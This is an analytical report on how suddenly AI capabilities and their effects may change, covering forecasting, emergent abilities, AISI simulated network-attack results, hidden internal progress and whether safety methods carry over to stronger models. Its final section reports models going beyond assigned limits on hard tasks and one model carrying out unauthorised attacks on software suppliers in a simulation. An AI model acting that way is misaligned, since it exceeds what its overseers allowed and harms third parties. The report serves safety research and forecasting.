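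If scores rise 14 points a year, a model released 60 days after the last record would need to gain about 9.3 points to count as a jump. Claude Fable 5.2 gained five points, too few to count. OpenAI's o1-mini qualified, with a jump worth about ten months of progress. If the first reasoning models were the only such episode since GPT-4, and these episodes come at random, the chance of at least one in two years is about 42%. A forecaster could use that as a starting estimate and adjust it.

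The rule applies to one release at a time, so steady acceleration is unlikely to trigger it. It would miss a leap that a company spread over several small releases, and any leap in abilities that benchmarks don't cover. Asking about three- and twelve-month jumps as well would show how large a jump people expect and give more answers to score.

It would be most informative to ask forecasters for the same probability conditional on AI leading more than half of the research at some top company by the end of 2027. Those who expect automated research to cause jumps, rather than only steepen the curve, should give a much higher number. AI systems could answer many such variants cheaply. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points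 out that this success is on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to find out whether AI can make good conditional forecasts.

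## How gradual capability growth can have sudden effects

A forecast of the Epoch index is a forecast of capability scores. The amount of useful work AI can finish, what outsiders know about AI, and its effects on the world can each change more abruptly than those scores. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats capability, deployment and societal change as separate forecasting targets. Researchers have studied capability most closely. METR and Epoch have years of capability scores, but there is no comparable record of how suddenly AI's effects arrive.

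### Reliability on long tasks

Many useful tasks require a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Task length it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
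| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

If an AI's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 99.9%, the gain is only about five percentage points, but the AI goes from useless to fairly dependable for someone who needs it to complete 100-step projects.

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of relation to argue that the length of task a model can complete grows hyperbolically with its accuracy on each step. Progress on short tests can therefore slow while progress on long projects, which may be worth more money, continues exponentially. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that steps are independent, but real systems can detect and undo mistakes, and earlier mistakes can lead to later ones.

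The ability to recover from mistakes can make the change much sharper. Suppose an AI succeeds at a long task 10% of the time. If a single error ruins the task, halving the error rate raises success to about 32%. If the AI instead gets three independent tries at each step and fails only when all three go wrong, halving the error rate per try makes failing a step one-eighth as likely, which raises success from 10% to about 75%.

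Researchers could find out which calculation is more accurate by recording, for a series of models, where long attempts fail and how often the AI recovers. They could then use the next model's performance on single steps to predict its success on long tasks before anyone runs them.

### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about language models that began in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities might appear just as unexpectedly.

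In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets 60% of digits right scores about 8%. At 80% it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a pass-or-fail benchmark measures the probability that a continuous score exceeds the pass mark, and that this probability can rise steeply even if the score changes smoothly.

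Under this explanation, some sudden abilities are predictable, but their effects are still sudden. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so people who rely on a model's answers see a sudden change when it starts getting every digit right. They could have predicted this change by tracking the model's accuracy on individual digits.

Scoring doesn't explain every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, cites studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in the models' internal representations. It concludes that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's mechanisms.

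*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models at each size trained from different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it. Some smaller models never did, and the others learned it at unpredictable points in training. The larger models learned it earlier on average.

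The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions. Over the same interval, the model developed new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. The suddenness therefore came at least partly from a change inside the model. But these models are tiny by current standards, and a broad index averages over thousands of skills, so it can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, as long as they appear at different times.

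*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when such a leap will come. In its experiments, a warning sign appeared about 84% of the way to the new ability, which would be around day 42 if the ability arrived on day 50 of a training run. The method needs a known precursor, and researchers don't know the precursors of most dangerous abilities.

A warning system must also avoid raising alarms when no new ability is about to appear. This is hard to test because AI companies train each leading model only once. The paper recommends building a library of blocked runs, in which researchers withhold the training signal that an ability needs, so any alarm during the run is false. A library covering several model sizes would be a good test of whether sudden abilities are predictable.

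### The UK's hardest simulated network

In recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a gradual gain in capability changed the outcome. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take people an estimated 20 hours to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

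The change was much more abrupt on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

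Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test conditions:

- The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards and had no internet access.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details.

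The result is therefore good evidence of a large gain in this setting but says little about attacks on a defended company.

The change between the same two generations was smaller on tests with more varied difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, and from 27% to 59% on simulated attack scenarios. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. An improvement of this size could take a model from never succeeding to always succeeding on one network, especially if the newer model recovers better from failed attempts.

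There are other possible explanations. AISI says both Astra models carried out original security research, which it had not seen in its simulated networks before, so they may have had a skill that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or a larger budget. Progress has also sped up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI put the doubling time for its cyber time horizon at 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, and that newer models then exceeded the projections.

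The next improvement also didn't show up in the pass rate, which stayed at 100%. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

To separate these explanations, AISI could run older and intermediate models on Zero Energy with several budgets and record how far each one gets. If partial progress rises smoothly, the pass mark caused the sudden change. If models all stall at the same point until one gets past it, a missing skill is the more likely cause. Repeating the test with human defenders would show whether the gain has much effect outside a simulation.

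### Progress that outsiders can't see

AI companies use and test models before they release them, so a change that was gradual inside a company can look sudden to everyone else. Longer gaps between releases make these jumps larger. If a company's models improved by 14 points a year on the Epoch index and it released only one a year, the public would see a single jump of 14 points.

There is little public evidence on how far internal models are ahead of released ones, and most of it comes from individual cases. In early August 2026, OpenAI described Astra as an upcoming model and said its preliminary results were too strong to rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release because of these results. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December,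 almost four months after OpenAI's first warning. AISI was testing a version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November, a week before the launch, so that version existed at least a week before the public release.

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is easier to measure. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI compared released models, so any lead a company has from unreleased models would add to this gap. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

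A constant delay between developing and releasing models can hide more and more progress if research speeds up. Suppose a company's best internal model is always three months ahead of its public one. While research moves at a steady pace, outsiders see the same progress three months late. If research then becomes ten times as fast, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The next release would look like an enormous jump, even though progress inside the company had been continuous. Safety delays could add to the effect, because companies have the most reason to hold back unusually capable models.

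RAND recommends that companies track the automation of their own research in a standard format, because outsiders who rely on indirect signs would get much less reliable results. A similar log could track progress in models that have not yet been released. Each company would run a fixed set of tests whenever staff began using a new internal model, deposit the dated scores with an outside body, and publish them after the model's release. Researchers could then plot the scores by date of first internal use and again by date of release. A jump that appears only in the release-date plot would come from release timing.

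### Unused compute and untried techniques

A jump can also be real inside the company if developers have an overhang, meaning compute, data or techniques that they aren't yet using effectively. In the most familiar version, a developer runs many copies of a new AI on chips it already has. Chan and colleagues estimate that the first AI able to do AI research could enlarge OpenAI's research workforce several thousandfold this way, although a shortage of experiments might keep progress from speeding up nearly as much.

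Existing models may also be capable of more than people ask of them. On AISI's 32-step network, models kept making progress as the institute raised the budget to 100 million tokens, and the institute expected larger budgets to bring further gains. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, raising the number of turns allowed on a security test from 300 to 600 narrowed the gap between two models. A user with a larger budget can get some of the benefit of a better model without waiting for its release. Neither result shows how many years of progress this overhang represents.

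An untried technique could have a larger effect, because everyone with enough compute could use it as soon as it became known. The forum post *takes on takeoff* describes how a technique could fail at small scale, however skilfully people apply it, and start to work once models are large enough. Many groups would then discover it at about the same time, so the discovery wouldn't depend on a lone genius. The post also notes that it is hard to know in advance which of the many failed ideas will later work.

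Baherwani and colleagues may have found a small example. On an artificial task that required a complicated attention pattern, an existing but little-used design called MLP-Mixer learned the pattern about ten times better than a Transformer did. When they built the correct pattern into a Transformer, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. They tested MLP-Mixer's advantage on only one artificial task, so it is weak evidence that a better design for language models already exists but hasn't been tried.

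If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a technique that makes training ten times as efficient equals one year of progress, and a thousandfold gain equals three. To estimate how large such gains could be, researchers could retest a fixed list of abandoned techniques every year at a series of increasing scales, recording how quickly each one improved and whether any overtook the standard method. To study unused run-time compute, they could retest old models with the latest tools and ten times the original compute per task. The improvement would show how much ability had been available when each model came out.

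### Organisations that adopt AI slowly

All these mechanisms make change more sudden, but the time people take to reorganise their work may slow it down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also argue that the speed of societal change will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

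Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to ask whether there are faster ways to test drugs, such as replacing some trials with computer simulations. Removing a major bottleneck like this could bring years of accumulated discoveries to patients within a short time, so slow adoption can delay AI's effects without making them gradual.

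Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, capability records based on checkable tasks will make AI seem closer to doing research alone than it is. The gap could also close abruptly, because acceptance is another pass mark, and papers may be getting better even while reviewers unanimously reject them.

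People who expect a fast takeoff reply that change inside AI companies doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. A company can use its own model the day training finishes, without needing customers, a sales department or a regulator's approval. But AI companies have bottlenecks too, such as human code review at Anthropic. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI companies will clear such bottlenecks faster than hospitals or governments do, and whether open-ended research is itself a bottleneck.

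Harmful uses are another exception. An attacker can use AI without waiting for the victim to adopt anything. If companies are slow to adopt stronger network defenses, the effects of a cyber-capable model are more sudden, because more targets are unprepared when it arrives.

Kapoor and colleagues have founded an organisation, STABL, that plans to study both adoption and progress on open-ended research. A useful study would record when particular capabilities were first convincingly demonstrated, when a fixed share of organisations began using them routinely, and when those organisations' output measurably changed. Comparing AI companies with hospitals, law firms and factories would show how much of the delay AI companies can avoid. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether the delays were getting shorter.

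### Safety methods on stronger models

For AI safety, the important question is whether a method that works on today's models will also work on somewhat stronger ones. Most of the reasons *takes on takeoff* gives for caring about jumps in capability concern this question. Techniques that worked before a jump may fail after it, and research on the earlier models may not apply to the later ones. Success with the earlier models may also make people overconfident. Some plans use one AI system to supervise a slightly more capable one, so they depend on the difference staying small.

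Suppose an AI model can reliably supervise a new model whose time horizon is no more than twice its own. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models released every three months would each be 0.8 doublings ahead of the last, so each could reliably supervise the next. If a new model instead jumped ahead by a year's worth of progress, or 3.3 doublings, its time horizon would be about ten times as long as its supervisor's.

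Small increases in capability are not automatically safe. If a safety method has a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation of AI systems to the next, the chance that it still works after ten generations is about 60%. In a fast takeoff, ten generations might pass within a year or two.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. *takes on takeoff* describes two possibilities. A model might start to think in a different way at some scale, so that earlier findings about its internal structure no longer apply. Or a familiar property might gradually get stronger until behaviour changes, while the structure stays much the same. Researchers would have a better chance of finding a safety method that still works after the second kind of change. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish the two.

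The evidence from actual models is mixed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an OpenAI test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet in a different simulation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Even within the same generation, good behaviour in one setting did not reliably carry over to another, so either result alone could mislead readers about whether the new model was safer.

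Methods can also fail to transfer between models. For example, Claude-based agents developed a supervision technique that didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

In a direct study, researchers would develop a set of safety methods on one model, including monitors, supervision techniques and training procedures. They would then apply these methods unchanged to a series of stronger models, including unreleased intermediate versions, and plot each method's failure rate against the gain in capability. A slow rise in failures would give developers some warning before a method became useless. A sudden rise would mean that success on the current model is little evidence of success on the next, even if capability scores had climbed smoothly between them.
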